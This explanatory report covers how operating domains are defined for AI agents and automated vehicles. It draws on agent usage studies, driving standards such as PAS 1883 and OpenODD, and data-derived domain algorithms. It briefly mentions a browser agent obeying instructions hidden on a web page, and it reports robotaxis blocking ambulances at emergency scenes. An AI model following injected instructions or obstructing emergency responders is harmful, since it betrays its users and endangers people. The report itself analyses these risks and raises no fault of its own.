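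New kinds of users sometimes bring familiar tasks. More than a quarter of what OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. An accountant who asks Codex for a script to sort invoices is giving it a task it was built for but, unlike a programmer, may not be able to tell whether the script works. If the original design assumed a user who could read code, the accountant's request falls outside that design even though the task fits it.

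OpenAI also encouraged the spread. It launched desktop apps, opened Codex to free accounts and released an update for knowledge work. It also ran internal training sessions, and in functions such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output rose from roughly 20% to 75% within a month. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (June 2026) declared that Codex was "no longer just a coding tool". Because OpenAI widened the declared domain too, the user counts cannot show how many people took Codex beyond coding on their own and how many did so at OpenAI's invitation. The Next Web points out that every statistic in the study comes from OpenAI, which has a financial interest in promoting Codex.

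Users also began to ask for bigger pieces of work. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The share of active users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Some of this rise could have come from users making more requests, which would give them more chances to make a long one. But if long requests had stayed the same share of all requests, and every user had been equally likely to make them, each user would have had to send about 14 times as many requests to produce that rise.

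The time estimates are approximate. On 1,000 programming-contest problems, they had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that a quarter of users "had delegated" work of more than eight hours, which is accurate but does not mean that Codex finished the work.

### How much authority people give agents

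In Anthropic's API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer.

Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that they were nearly always right when they indicated no human involvement, but sometimes wrong when they indicated some. Such errors can occur with an agent that moderates users' messages, because it handles a lot of human writing with no human in charge. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, some customers may have staff who review an agent's work later, which Claude could not detect.

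The 0.8% is a share of calls, so it may understate how many tasks involve something irreversible. An agent that in every task edited files 124 times and then emailed a customer would have this rate, although every task included an irreversible action. The invoice agent might make four harmless calls to read an invoice, find the order, compare the amounts and look for an earlier payment, then make a fifth call to pay.

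For Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions. At the time of the study, the product asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble, but it acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

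Part of the rise could also come from users who distrusted the agent leaving, even if nobody who stayed changed their habits. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who tried the agent and did not trust it would mostly have left long before reaching that number.

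A product's default settings also affect how much authority users give an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that, on most plans, an automated check would by default review each action instead of the user. Anthropic says that in its tests the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. After the change, a user who never opens the settings grants the agent more authority than a similar user did in February.

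Anthropic argues that people could give agents more freedom than they do, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Even at the 99.9th percentile, turns lasted about 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. Yet METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concedes that the two figures are not directly comparable, since METR's measures how long the work would take a human and Anthropic's measures how long the agent ran.

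METR's figure also assumes a success rate of 50%. Someone who would lose money whenever the agent failed has good reason not to give it a task it completes half the time. Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these users are experts working on software, which they can run to see whether it works.

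Developers often limit how much an agent can do on its own. In Pan and colleagues' 2025 survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, and 16 had their agents follow a workflow laid out in advance. One agent helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, but it decides how to carry out each part. Another agent investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change the live system.

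The teams said they set these limits because they could not otherwise make the agents reliable enough. A log would show the short runs without the reason for them. But the survey answers come from builders, who know what they designed and may not know everything users do with it, so the survey is closer to evidence about declared domains than about observed use.

Supervision also depends on how many agents a person has to watch. Johnston and colleagues found that 67.4% of organisational Codex users never ran two agents at once during a week in June 2026. Among OpenAI's staff, 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point, and could hardly have followed every step.

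### Narrow tools and open environments

A limit on the number of steps offers little protection if an agent's tools let it do almost anything in a single step. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers bundle these tools into small programs called servers, which users install.

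Stein used a Claude model to sort the tools by effect and by environment. Some tools read data, some help the agent reason, and *action tools* change something outside the agent. A *narrow-purpose* tool works in a constrained environment, such as a single payment service. A *general-purpose* tool gives access to an unconstrained environment, for example by letting the agent control a web browser or run any code.

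Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%. The general-purpose share of published servers stayed close to 21%, so that second rise came from what people chose to install, not from what developers offered. The two trends are related, since 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that can act. Stein concludes that the agent actions that could do the most harm happen where there is least control.

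General-purpose tools also make a domain much harder to describe. If the invoice agent can pay only through a tool that accepts approved suppliers and amounts under 5,000 euros, its developer can list everything the agent might do with the company's money. If it works through a browser logged in to the company's bank, it could also change the company's address, apply for a loan or obey instructions hidden on a web page, and the record would show only that it used a browser. Stein expects tool counts to reveal less about agents' work as general-purpose tools spread.

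The download figures count installations, so Stein could not see whether an agent ever called a tool. They were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and they exclude companies' private tools. The split between narrow and general-purpose tools is also uncertain, because human experts agreed with the model's labels only 72% of the time. They agreed 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts, so the rise in action tools is more certain than the nine-point rise in general-purpose tools.

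Stein also counted the servers that can make payments. There were 47 in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

### Advertised uses

Companies advertise agents to the public for a different mix of work than most usage records show. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) reviewed the marketing of 102 products and found three broad uses: operating other software for the user, creating things such as slides and websites, and researching or recommending. Their examples include a trip-matching agent from Expedia and Gamma, which makes slide decks. Coding features heavily in most of the usage records. The difference is partly due to the choice of products, since Shome and colleagues left out those aimed only at developers or specialists. Perplexity's Comet, which people use for tasks such as booking flights, may be a fairer comparison, and computing accounts for 30%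 of its queries.

The researchers then asked 31 people who were new to agents to try typical advertised tasks with two products, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. They planned a holiday, made a presentation or worked out how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most succeeded, but the researchers had deliberately chosen simple tasks. The agents' abilities often did not match what participants expected, and participants had little basis for deciding how far to trust the agents. An advertised use may therefore be rare in the records because people do not want it, or because they cannot work out how to get an agent to do it.

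### What usage records leave out

The invoice company never gives its agent credit notes. No one can tell from its log whether the clerks distrust the agent, don't know it can handle credit notes, or are following the developer's instructions. The low rate of irreversible actions in Anthropic's sample is similarly ambiguous. If companies withhold dangerous permissions because they fear mistakes, the records will contain few dangerous mistakes, but that is not evidence that granting those permissions would be safe.

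Rare conditions may be missing from a log by chance. Suppose the company's log of 10,000 invoices contains none with 400 lines. If a share *p* of all invoices is that long, and they arrive at random, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^10,000. For a share of one in 10,000, this is about 37%. For a share of three in 10,000, it is about 5%. A company that processes 100,000 invoices a year could therefore receive about 30 of this length annually, even though its log contained none.

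Privacy rules remove more of the unusual cases. Anthropic drops groups of similar actions that involve too few calls or customers, and Johnston and colleagues leave out types of user who make up less than 0.3% of accounts. In a population of a million accounts, that could exclude a group of almost 3,000 people. The rules protect customers, but they also discard the unusual uses that a safety engineer would most want to see, so a formal domain built from such data has the same gaps. A larger sample would not reveal conditions that nobody recorded, such as the quality of a photograph.

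An agent's records also tend to stop at the tool call. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it believes many apparent data thefts were tests. When the invoice agent pays an invoice that the company has already paid, its log shows a successful payment, and someone may discover the mistake weeks later while reconciling the accounts in a different system. The team behind the insurance agent that Pan and colleagues describe similarly learns of errors only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

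The records also don't show whether a use was acceptable. The Codex classifier's finance and accounting category mentions invoices, but it would not separate an English invoice for 3,000 euros from a German one for 30,000. Its recruiting category would presumably cover requests to draft an interview invitation and to rank the applicants, though ranking them could make the system high-risk under EU law. If the invoice company's log includes language and amount, a manager can compare it with the declaration and find the 600 invoices that fell outside it. To decide whether to keep allowing such invoices, the manager also needs to know how many the agent got wrong and what each mistake cost, which requires someone to check the payments.

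## How experts write a domain down

A new system has no records of use, so its engineers must describe its domain from what they already know. They choose the parameters that matter, such as rain and road type, and set a permitted range for each. They then state how the parameters depend on one another, decide what to exclude, and derive test scenarios from the result. Road engineers have published the most detailed standards for this work.

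### Choosing parameters and setting ranges

A domain's *taxonomy* is the list of its parameters and their permitted ranges. Engineers can usually start from an existing one. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), known as PAS 1883, groups the parameters for automated vehicles under three headings. *Scenery* covers things that do not move, such as lanes, junctions and tunnels. *Environmental conditions* include weather, light, smoke and the car's radio and satellite connections. *Dynamic elements* are the other traffic and the car's own speed.

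Each heading has narrower categories under it. Junctions, for example, include roundabouts, which can be normal, compact, double, large or mini. If an engineer writes only "roundabouts", the car has to handle all five types.

Ranges need units, such as millimetres an hour for rain. BSI suggests calling rain light below 2.5 millimetres an hour, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100, and a cloudburst above that. Engineers must also state the time and area over which they measure rain, because it can change within seconds and over tens of metres. Suppose a car's rain limit is 10 millimetres an hour, averaged over an hour. The car could spend twelve minutes in rain of 50 millimetres an hour and stay within the limit if the other 48 minutes were dry.

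People usually describe fog and smoke by visibility, but BSI points out that visibility relates to human eyesight and applies directly only to sensors that use visible light.

One of BSI's worked examples is the Capri Project, which ran an off-road trial of automated vehicles at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. Its domain was space shared with pedestrians and cyclists, in winds of up to 15 metres a second and rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. The domain allowed cracks in the surface but not potholes.

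### Relations between parameters

Separate ranges for each parameter cannot express a limit that depends on another condition. Engineers need an *ontology*, which states the relations between the parameters, to express such limits. In BSI's example, a car may drive at up to 70 mph without rain and up to 40 mph in rain.

Suppose this car is doing 65 mph when a shower begins. The speed and the rain are each within their allowed ranges, but the combination puts the car outside its domain. It can get back inside by slowing down. If the domain were limited to daylight and the sun went down, the car could not get back inside by changing how it drives.

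Engineers often write a domain as a checklist, which is easy to fill in but tends to lose the relations between conditions. BSI prints a sample checklist with a "Yes" beside motorways, then describes the same domain in sentences that exclude motorways in rain. Someone using only the checklist would miss this exception and send the car onto a motorway in the rain.

### From a British list to an international format

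PAS 1883 informed an international standard, ISO 34503. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) sets requirements for the taxonomy and for the format engineers use to define a domain with it. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), BSI then turned PAS 1883 into a guide to the ISO standard and removed the content that ISO had superseded. According to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the guide explains how to describe wind and rain over space and time, and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users. It does not cover how a car should monitor these conditions while it drives.

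Software needs a stricter format than a human reader does. In April 2025 ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, released OpenODD 1.0.0 (ASAM, 2025). Engineers can use it to write a domain as a spreadsheet, as structured text or in a language for test scenarios, and to translate it between formats.

In the concept paper that preceded the standard, ASAM compares a domain to a database query that returns true or false for every possible situation. Every vague word therefore has to be replaced with a threshold. One example defines heavy rain as more than 5 millimetres an hour with drops more than 1 millimetre across. Rain of 6 millimetres an hour with large drops would be heavy by that definition and moderate by BSI's, so two developers who both exclude "heavy rain" may exclude different weather.

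A shared format also lets people compare the conditions a vehicle was designed for with the conditions in a particular place. In ASAM's hypothetical example, a city has dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow, and the vehicle was designed for none of these, so it should not drive itself there. Traffic in the city can also reach 60 km/h, while the vehicle's top speed is 50 km/h, but that difference alone would not rule the vehicle out, because a slow vehicle may still cope with faster traffic around it.

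ASAM calls the real conditions the *operational domain* to distinguish them from the ODD, the conditions engineers designed for. People often confuse the two. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) attributes the confusion to ambiguous terms in earlier definitions and proposes formal definitions of both.

### Driver and vehicle in the Chinese standard

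BSI's 2020 specification left the human driver out of the domain. China's GB/T 45312-2025 brings the driver in, along with the state of the vehicle, and calls the result the "designed operating conditions". 车圈寻访社 (2026), in *自动驾驶汽车的设计运行条件具体指什么？*, a Chinese motoring explainer, describes three groups of conditions:

- The *environment* includes details as fine as ruts, manhole covers and grades of visibility.
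- The *driver's state* includes attention, posture and seat belt, for systems that may need a person to take over.
- The *vehicle's state* includes its speed and acceleration and whether its sensors and map are working.

If a driver falls asleep in a Level 3 car on a clear motorway, the car is still within its ODD because the road and weather haven't changed, but under the Chinese standard it would presumably be outside its operating conditions.

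According to 车圈寻访社, the manufacturer must also declare each listed condition "allowed" or "not allowed". The system has to recognise an allowed condition and keep driving. If a condition is not allowed, the system must refuse to start or withdraw safely. Somebody still has to decide what to do about conditions that are not on the list.

### What an unlisted condition means

Conditions that a description does not mention are allowed if the description is *permissive* and excluded if it is *restrictive*. BSI prints the Capri trial's domain both as a checklist and in sentences. The sentence about the surface allows "mirage, snow, standing water, wet road" and does not mention ice, so it allows ice if read as permissive and excludes it if read as restrictive.

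| How the reader takes the sentence | Is an icy path inside the domain? |
|---|---|
| Permissive | Yes, because nothing excludes it |
| Restrictive | No, because nothing permits it |

The checklist has a "No" beside ice, so the restrictive reading is correct. In the checklist, snow and standing water are also acceptable only in small depths, a limit that is missing from the sentences on either reading.

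ASAM generally recommends restrictive descriptions but considers permissive ones useful for wide domains. If a developer forgets to set a lane width in a permissive description, it implies that the vehicle can use a lane 1.5 metres wide, which is too narrow for most cars. Developers can also mix the two, because OpenODD lets them choose a mode for the whole domain or for a single attribute (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025, *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*).

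Some conditions are missing from the taxonomy. ASAM quotes an earlier project's argument that a restrictive description clearly puts these conditions outside the domain, whereas a permissive one leaves their status unclear. Putting them outside fits SAE International's definition of an ODD, since engineers can hardly have "specifically designed" a system for something they did not foresee.

However, a restrictive description excludes far too much if taken literally. If the invoice developer's declaration is restrictive, the crumpled photographs are outside it because it does not mention image quality. But invoices in blue ink and invoices that arrive on a Tuesday are also outside it, because it does not mention those either. The rule is workable only once the developer has published a list of the parameters that count. If image quality is not on that list, the company can fairly say that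 nobody told it to check.

### Boxes, polytopes and logical rules

The simplest mathematical form for a domain is a set of independent ranges. With two parameters these make a rectangle, and with more they make a higher-dimensional *box*. Take BSI's car again and suppose that it may drive in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. If *r* is the rain and *v* the speed in mph, the box is

0 ≤ *r* ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ *v* ≤ 70.

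This box allows 70 mph in the heaviest permitted rain, which nobody intended. The engineer could lower the box's maximum speed to 40 mph, but that would also limit the car to 40 mph on a dry motorway. Any box that includes both 70 mph in the dry and 40 mph in the wet also includes 70 mph in the wet.

A *convex polytope* is a region with flat sides, which may slope. The engineer can replace the limit of 70 mph with

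*v* + 3*r* ≤ 70,

so that the top speed falls steadily from 70 mph in the dry to 40 mph at 10 millimetres an hour. This removes the worst corner of the box. But in a convex region, the straight line between any two permitted points also has to lie inside. The point halfway between 70 mph in the dry and 40 mph in the heaviest rain is 55 mph at 5 millimetres an hour, so every convex description that includes the first two points must include the third as well. BSI's rule forbids it.

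A *logical predicate*, a statement that is true or false of each situation, can express the rule exactly:

(*r* = 0 and *v* ≤ 70) or (0 < *r* ≤ 10 and *v* ≤ 40).

| Situation | BSI's rule | Box | Polytope | Predicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 mph, dry | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| 40 mph, 10 mm/h | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| 55 mph, 5 mm/h | Outside | Inside | Inside | Outside |
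| 70 mph, 10 mm/h | Outside | Inside | Outside | Outside |

The predicate expresses the rule exactly, but the rule may not reflect the car's abilities, since a few drops of drizzle would cut the permitted speed from 70 to 40 mph. If the car's grip and vision worsen gradually, the sloping side of the polytope may describe its abilities better. Engineers who derive a domain from data can also fit curved boundaries, for example with kernel functions.

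Predicates also become hard to follow as exceptions pile up, and may contradict each other. ASAM wants software to check for contradictions whenever engineers combine descriptions.

### From a description to tests

Engineers need more than a list of conditions to test a car. ASAM distinguishes a domain, which might include T-junctions and passenger cars, from a *scenario*, which also specifies what each car does. To test the rain rule, an engineer might write three scenarios. In the first, the car cruises at 70 mph in the dry. In the second, a shower starts while the car is cruising at that speed. In the third, the rain passes the limit and the car has to reach a minimal risk condition. The second and third matter most for safety because they test the car at the edges of its domain.

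Nobody can test every combination of conditions. BSI's suggested bands, with "none" added for rain and snow, give six levels of rain, four of snow and thirteen of wind, or 312 weather combinations. BSI also lists seven types of drivable area, from motorways to shared space, which bring the total to 2,184 without counting light, traffic or junctions. Some of these combinations, such as a cloudburst during heavy snow, will hardly ever occur.

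Scenarios can also expose mistakes in the description. For farm machinery, Felske and colleagues build scenarios from a seven-layer model, in which one layer covers the work itself, such as threshing or seeding. They then check the description against the scenarios, correct any mistakes, such as a missing condition that a scenario needs, and repeat.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that tests of machine-learning systems must also reflect how often each condition occurs. He imagines a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%, so both testers' figures would mislead a German customer.

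Wiesbrock's remedy is to add probabilities to the ontology. He asks engineers for the overall frequency of each condition and a formula for each dependency, and has algorithms work out the rest. Recording the chance of every condition given every other would require enormous tables, and changing one range would mean changing many entries.

Dependencies between conditions are essential to describing a domain. If it rains on 10% of journeys and is dark on 40%, journeys that are both dark and rainy could make up anywhere from 0% to 10% of the total. The share would be 4% if rain and darkness were independent, but higher in a place where it rains mostly at night.

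A probabilistic model describes how often conditions occur, whereas a box, a polytope or a predicate defines which conditions are permitted. Driving at 70 mph in heavy rain does not become acceptable just because it is rare. The model helps a tester estimate how well the system will do on average, provided the frequencies are right for the place where people will use the system.

An average can also hide a serious failure. Suppose a robotaxi meets an emergency scene on one trip in 5,000. A representative test of 10,000 trips would include about two. If the car blocked an ambulance both times and did everything else perfectly, it would score 99.98%. Engineers therefore need to test rare, dangerous situations far more often than a representative test would, and report those results separately.

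### An emergency scene in a permitted city

In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless cars about their vehicles repeatedly interfering with police, firefighters and paramedics (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. HotHardware's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* describes a case in Austin, where a robotaxi froze in front of an ambulance heading to the victims of a shooting, and a police officer had to drive the car out of the way.

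Suppose a robotaxi's domain includes every street in a city, by day and night, in dry weather or light rain. On a dry evening, a house on one of these streets catches fire, and the robotaxi drives up to smoke, cones, an ambulance, a hose across the road and an officer waving cars through a red light. The car is still inside its domain, judged by place, time and weather.

A more detailed taxonomy would only partly help. BSI's list already includes smoke, cones, temporary emergency signs, ambulances and police vehicles, but it has no entry for the hose or the officer's gesture. More importantly, a "Yes" beside ambulances means that the car may drive where there are ambulances, but not that it will make way for one. The car's behavior belongs in a scenario, and if engineers derive their scenarios from the list one item at a time, they may never write the one in which an officer overrules a traffic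 light.

The developer could exclude emergency scenes from the domain, but a fire isn't marked on the car's map, so the car would have to recognise the scene to know that it had left its domain. Part of NHTSA's complaint is that cars fail to recognise such scenes. Even a car that recognised the scene would need somewhere to go, because the usual minimal risk condition is a stop, and a stopped car can block an ambulance.

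NHTSA told developers that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and that the inability to respond to them is a "functional insufficiency". Safety engineers use that term for a shortcoming in a system's specification or performance when nothing has broken. The agency apparently expects developers to fix the cars, not just exclude those scenes. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* announced meetings with developers by the end of the month and said the agency had begun work on performance standards.

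### Whether a description has to be complete

ASAM accepts that no description can cover everything a car might meet, because nobody can specify an open world in advance. An engineer can make a description complete relative to a taxonomy by marking each item as inside or outside the domain, but the taxonomy can never be exhaustive. A developer could therefore truthfully call its description complete even if nobody had thought to include fire hoses in the taxonomy.

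Defenders of expert descriptions can reply that most omissions do not matter. A robotaxi's domain needs to cover only the conditions that could lead to harm, so it can leave out the many that could not, such as the colour of the houses. An opinion piece in Streetsblog proposes a similar approach for the coming American standards. Manufacturers would have to identify high-risk situations in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions, temporary street conditions or other people's safety, and demonstrate what the vehicle does in each.

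This reply is strongest when engineers organise the list by harm instead of by cause. A single entry, "the car blocks an emergency vehicle", covers fires, shootings and emergencies that nobody has imagined. Engineers can then test whether the car gets out of the way in many settings, without first listing every reason an ambulance might be there.

But the experts also have to think of the harms. Streetsblog cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's robotaxis were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but notes that crash statistics do not capture blocked emergency responders. Engineers who listed harms from crash reports would probably have left out blocked ambulances, since the person harmed may be a patient several streets away. They could learn that their list was incomplete from a single new kind of harm, but they could not prove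 it complete with any number of safe trips.

However, emergency scenes are weak evidence that experts cannot foresee what matters. BSI's list included ambulances and police vehicles in 2020, six years before NHTSA's letter. Experts had named the main elements of these scenes, but the cars still could not deal with them.

A list of harms for the invoice agent might begin with paying the wrong amount, paying the wrong supplier and paying twice. A rule that compares every payment with earlier ones would stop the second payment of 1,200 euros, whether the cause was a note in German or a crumpled photograph. It would not catch a bank account number that the agent misread from the same photograph, so someone would have to anticipate that error too.

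## Deriving a domain from data

An engineer who writes a domain by hand has to think of every condition that matters. The alternative is to record the conditions in which a system has operated and have an algorithm draw a boundary around them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center present such an algorithm in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). They argue that the range of a single parameter is often evident, but the relations between parameters can be almost impossible to define in advance.

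Deriving a domain from data reverses the usual order of work. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a process in which engineers first need a well-defined and validated ODD and then sample their data from it. They can therefore compare the data with the domain and look for gaps. Engineers lose this check if they define the domain from the data, because the data will always cover a domain that was defined to fit them.

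### From recorded conditions to a boundary

Each recorded condition is a point, with one coordinate for each parameter. The algorithm merges duplicates and uses the remaining points as *anchors*. Any other point has an *affinity* to each anchor, a number between 0 and 1 that falls with distance along a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve called a kernel. With a single parameter, the affinity of a point *x* to the anchor at *x*ᵢ is

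*a*ᵢ(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − *x*ᵢ)² / 2*σ*ᵢ²),

where the variance *σ*ᵢ² sets the width of the curve. The algorithm then combines the affinities to all *N* anchors:

*A*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *a*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *a*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *a*ₙ(*x*)), with *n* = *N*.

This is also the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. A point near several anchors scores higher than a point near only one, but never above 1. A point is inside the domain if its combined affinity reaches a threshold.

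In an invented example, rain is the only parameter, measured in centimetres an hour, and a car has driven in the dry and in rain of 1 centimetre an hour. The anchors are at 0 and 1, each with a variance of 0.25. At 0.5, the affinity to each anchor is 0.607, so the combined affinity is 1 − (1 − 0.607)², or 0.845. At 2, the affinity to the nearer anchor is 0.135, and the other anchor raises the combined affinity only to 0.136. With a threshold of 0.5, the domain would extend to 1.59 centimetres an hour, although the heaviest rain the car has driven in was 1 centimetre an hour.

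Now suppose the engineers know that 2 centimetres an hour is outside the domain, perhaps because the cameras failed at that level in a test. They cap its affinity at 0.1. The algorithm finds the outside point with the highest affinity, picks the anchor that contributes most to that affinity, and shrinks the anchor's variance by a fixed factor. Here it halves the variance of the anchor at 1.

| | Before | After |
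|---|---|---|
| Affinity at 0.5 cm/h | 0.845 | 0.751 |
| Affinity at 2 cm/h | 0.136 | 0.019 |
| Heaviest rain inside the domain, at a threshold of 0.5 | 1.59 cm/h | 1.42 cm/h |

One step is enough in this case. With more outside points, the algorithm repeats the step until all of them are below the maximum. Christensen and colleagues prove that it always finishes, but the algorithm guarantees nothing about dangerous conditions missing from the list of outside points.

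The example also shows why the algorithm merges duplicates. Ten copies of the record at 1 would have raised the original affinity at 2 from 0.136 to 0.77. The car would have seemed ready for heavier rain only because it had driven through the same lighter rain ten times.

The algorithm sets the variances from the distances between neighbouring anchors, so engineers do not have to choose them by hand. Anchors in crowded regions get curves wide enough to bridge the gaps, and isolated anchors get much narrower ones. The curves also have to narrow as records accumulate, because many small affinities add up. In one test with fixed variances, the domain's maximum overshoot past the true boundary grew from 1.0 to 3.4 units as the researchers added anchors. With variances set from the data, the overshoot shrank to 0.1 units.

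To set the threshold, engineers hold back some of the records and decide what share of legitimate future conditions they will accept wrongly excluding. If they accept 10% and hold back 99 records, the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity among those records. A new condition from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold and being wrongly excluded. This method does not limit how often the algorithm admits conditions that should be outside the domain.

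### Tests on known shapes

Christensen and colleagues first tested the algorithm on five artificial domains with known boundaries. Four were two-dimensional: a square with one corner cut off, a ring, two separate discs and a curved "banana". The fifth had five dimensions. The researchers scattered 1,000 anchors inside each domain and scored 100,000 other points inside and outside it.

They compared the results with those of six existing methods. Two, kernel density estimation and Gaussian mixtures, are standard ways to estimate where data are concentrated. Another is the *convex hull*, the smallest convex region that contains every anchor. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if a method ranks every inside point above every outside point.

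| Method | Cut square | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

The Gaussian mixture did better on all five shapes, and Christensen and colleagues do not claim to estimate density better than other methods. They aim to produce a domain that a regulator could examine. Their algorithm excludes every point known to lie outside the domain. It also gives the same result whatever the order of the records, which they say was not true of the earlier data-based work by Kaakai and colleagues.

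The researchers also fixed the threshold at 0.5 and measured each region's overlap with the true one by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. The algorithm scored 0.855 on the two discs and 0.775 on the banana, against 0.488 and 0.338 for the convex hull. On the ring, the hull scored slightly higher, 0.898 against 0.892, even though it filled in the entire hole. The hole is only a sixteenth of the area within the ring's outer edge, so filling it in lowers the score only slightly. If the hole contained the conditions in which the system crashes, the hull would be a much worse choice than the algorithm.

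In five dimensions, a threshold of 0.5 produced a domain that included 86% of the points that should have been outside. Thresholds set from held-back records excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points in tests on the cut square, the ring and the five-dimensional domain.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

For a more realistic test, Christensen and colleagues used two simplified versions of ACAS X, a new generation of systems that tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft. One advises pilots to climb or descend, based on the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they are closest and the previous advice. The other advises pilots to turn left or right. Earlier research had defined a domain for each version, so the team could compare those domains with the ones they derived from data.

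They built the vertical domain from 622,110 recorded states and the horizontal one from 385,925, and checked each against a million test points. *Precision* is the share of admitted points that belong in the known domain, and *recall* is the share of points in the known domain that the algorithm admits. The threshold allowed for 10% mistaken exclusions.

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Test points inside the known domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
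| Precision | Above 99% | Above 99% |
| Recall | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The algorithm almost never included a point outside the known domain, but it left out about two-fifths of the points inside it in the vertical case and more than half in the horizontal case. Christensen and colleagues explain that the recorded data contain no states from large parts of the known domains. More records of the same kind would hardly help, since at the lowest threshold tested, 5,000 randomly chosen anchors gave the same recall in the vertical case, about 63%, as all 622,110.

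In a separate experiment, the researchers cut a hole in the vertical domain by removing every state in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of new points from the hole. The algorithm admitted 4.2% when its only information about the hole was the absence of records there. When they supplied records from the hole, labeled as outside the domain, the figure fell to 0.55%. This took 4,389 adjustments, which affected only 235 of the 20,000 anchors.

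The aviation case is a weak test of the claim that data reveal relations between parameters, because the known domains contain none. Each domain is an independent range for each parameter, which an expert could write on a checklist. People still had to choose the parameters and a way to measure distance between conditions. The horizontal system uses compass angles, and the algorithm treats −180° and 180° as far apart even though they are the same direction.

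### Finding where a trained model works

A system can also fail in conditions that its records cover well. In their 2024 position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid, safety researchers at the University of York, therefore propose starting from the trained model. They argue that people describe a domain in terms of roads and weather, whereas a model processes arrays of numbers. The model may handle fog that is hard for a human driver, yet fail on a scene that no human would find difficult. They show a photograph of street art on a building that an object detector labelled as a bus, an error that an engineer could fail to anticipate even after listing every road type and every kind of weather.

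Their more serious example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and lost the pedestrian's path history each time. Ryan and McDermid think a more detailed human description and more tests of unusual cases would "at best" close a few more gaps, and might give engineers false confidence.

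Ryan and McDermid would still have engineers design and train the model from a human description. The engineers would then "interrogate" the model to find where it actually works and translate the gaps into terms useful for safety analysis. If a gap is dangerous, they would first look for a remedy elsewhere in the system. They would retrain only if the risk were severe and nothing else dealt with it more effectively, since retraining can change where the model works and force them to redo the safety analysis. The paper contains no experiment, and Ryan and McDermid are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be".

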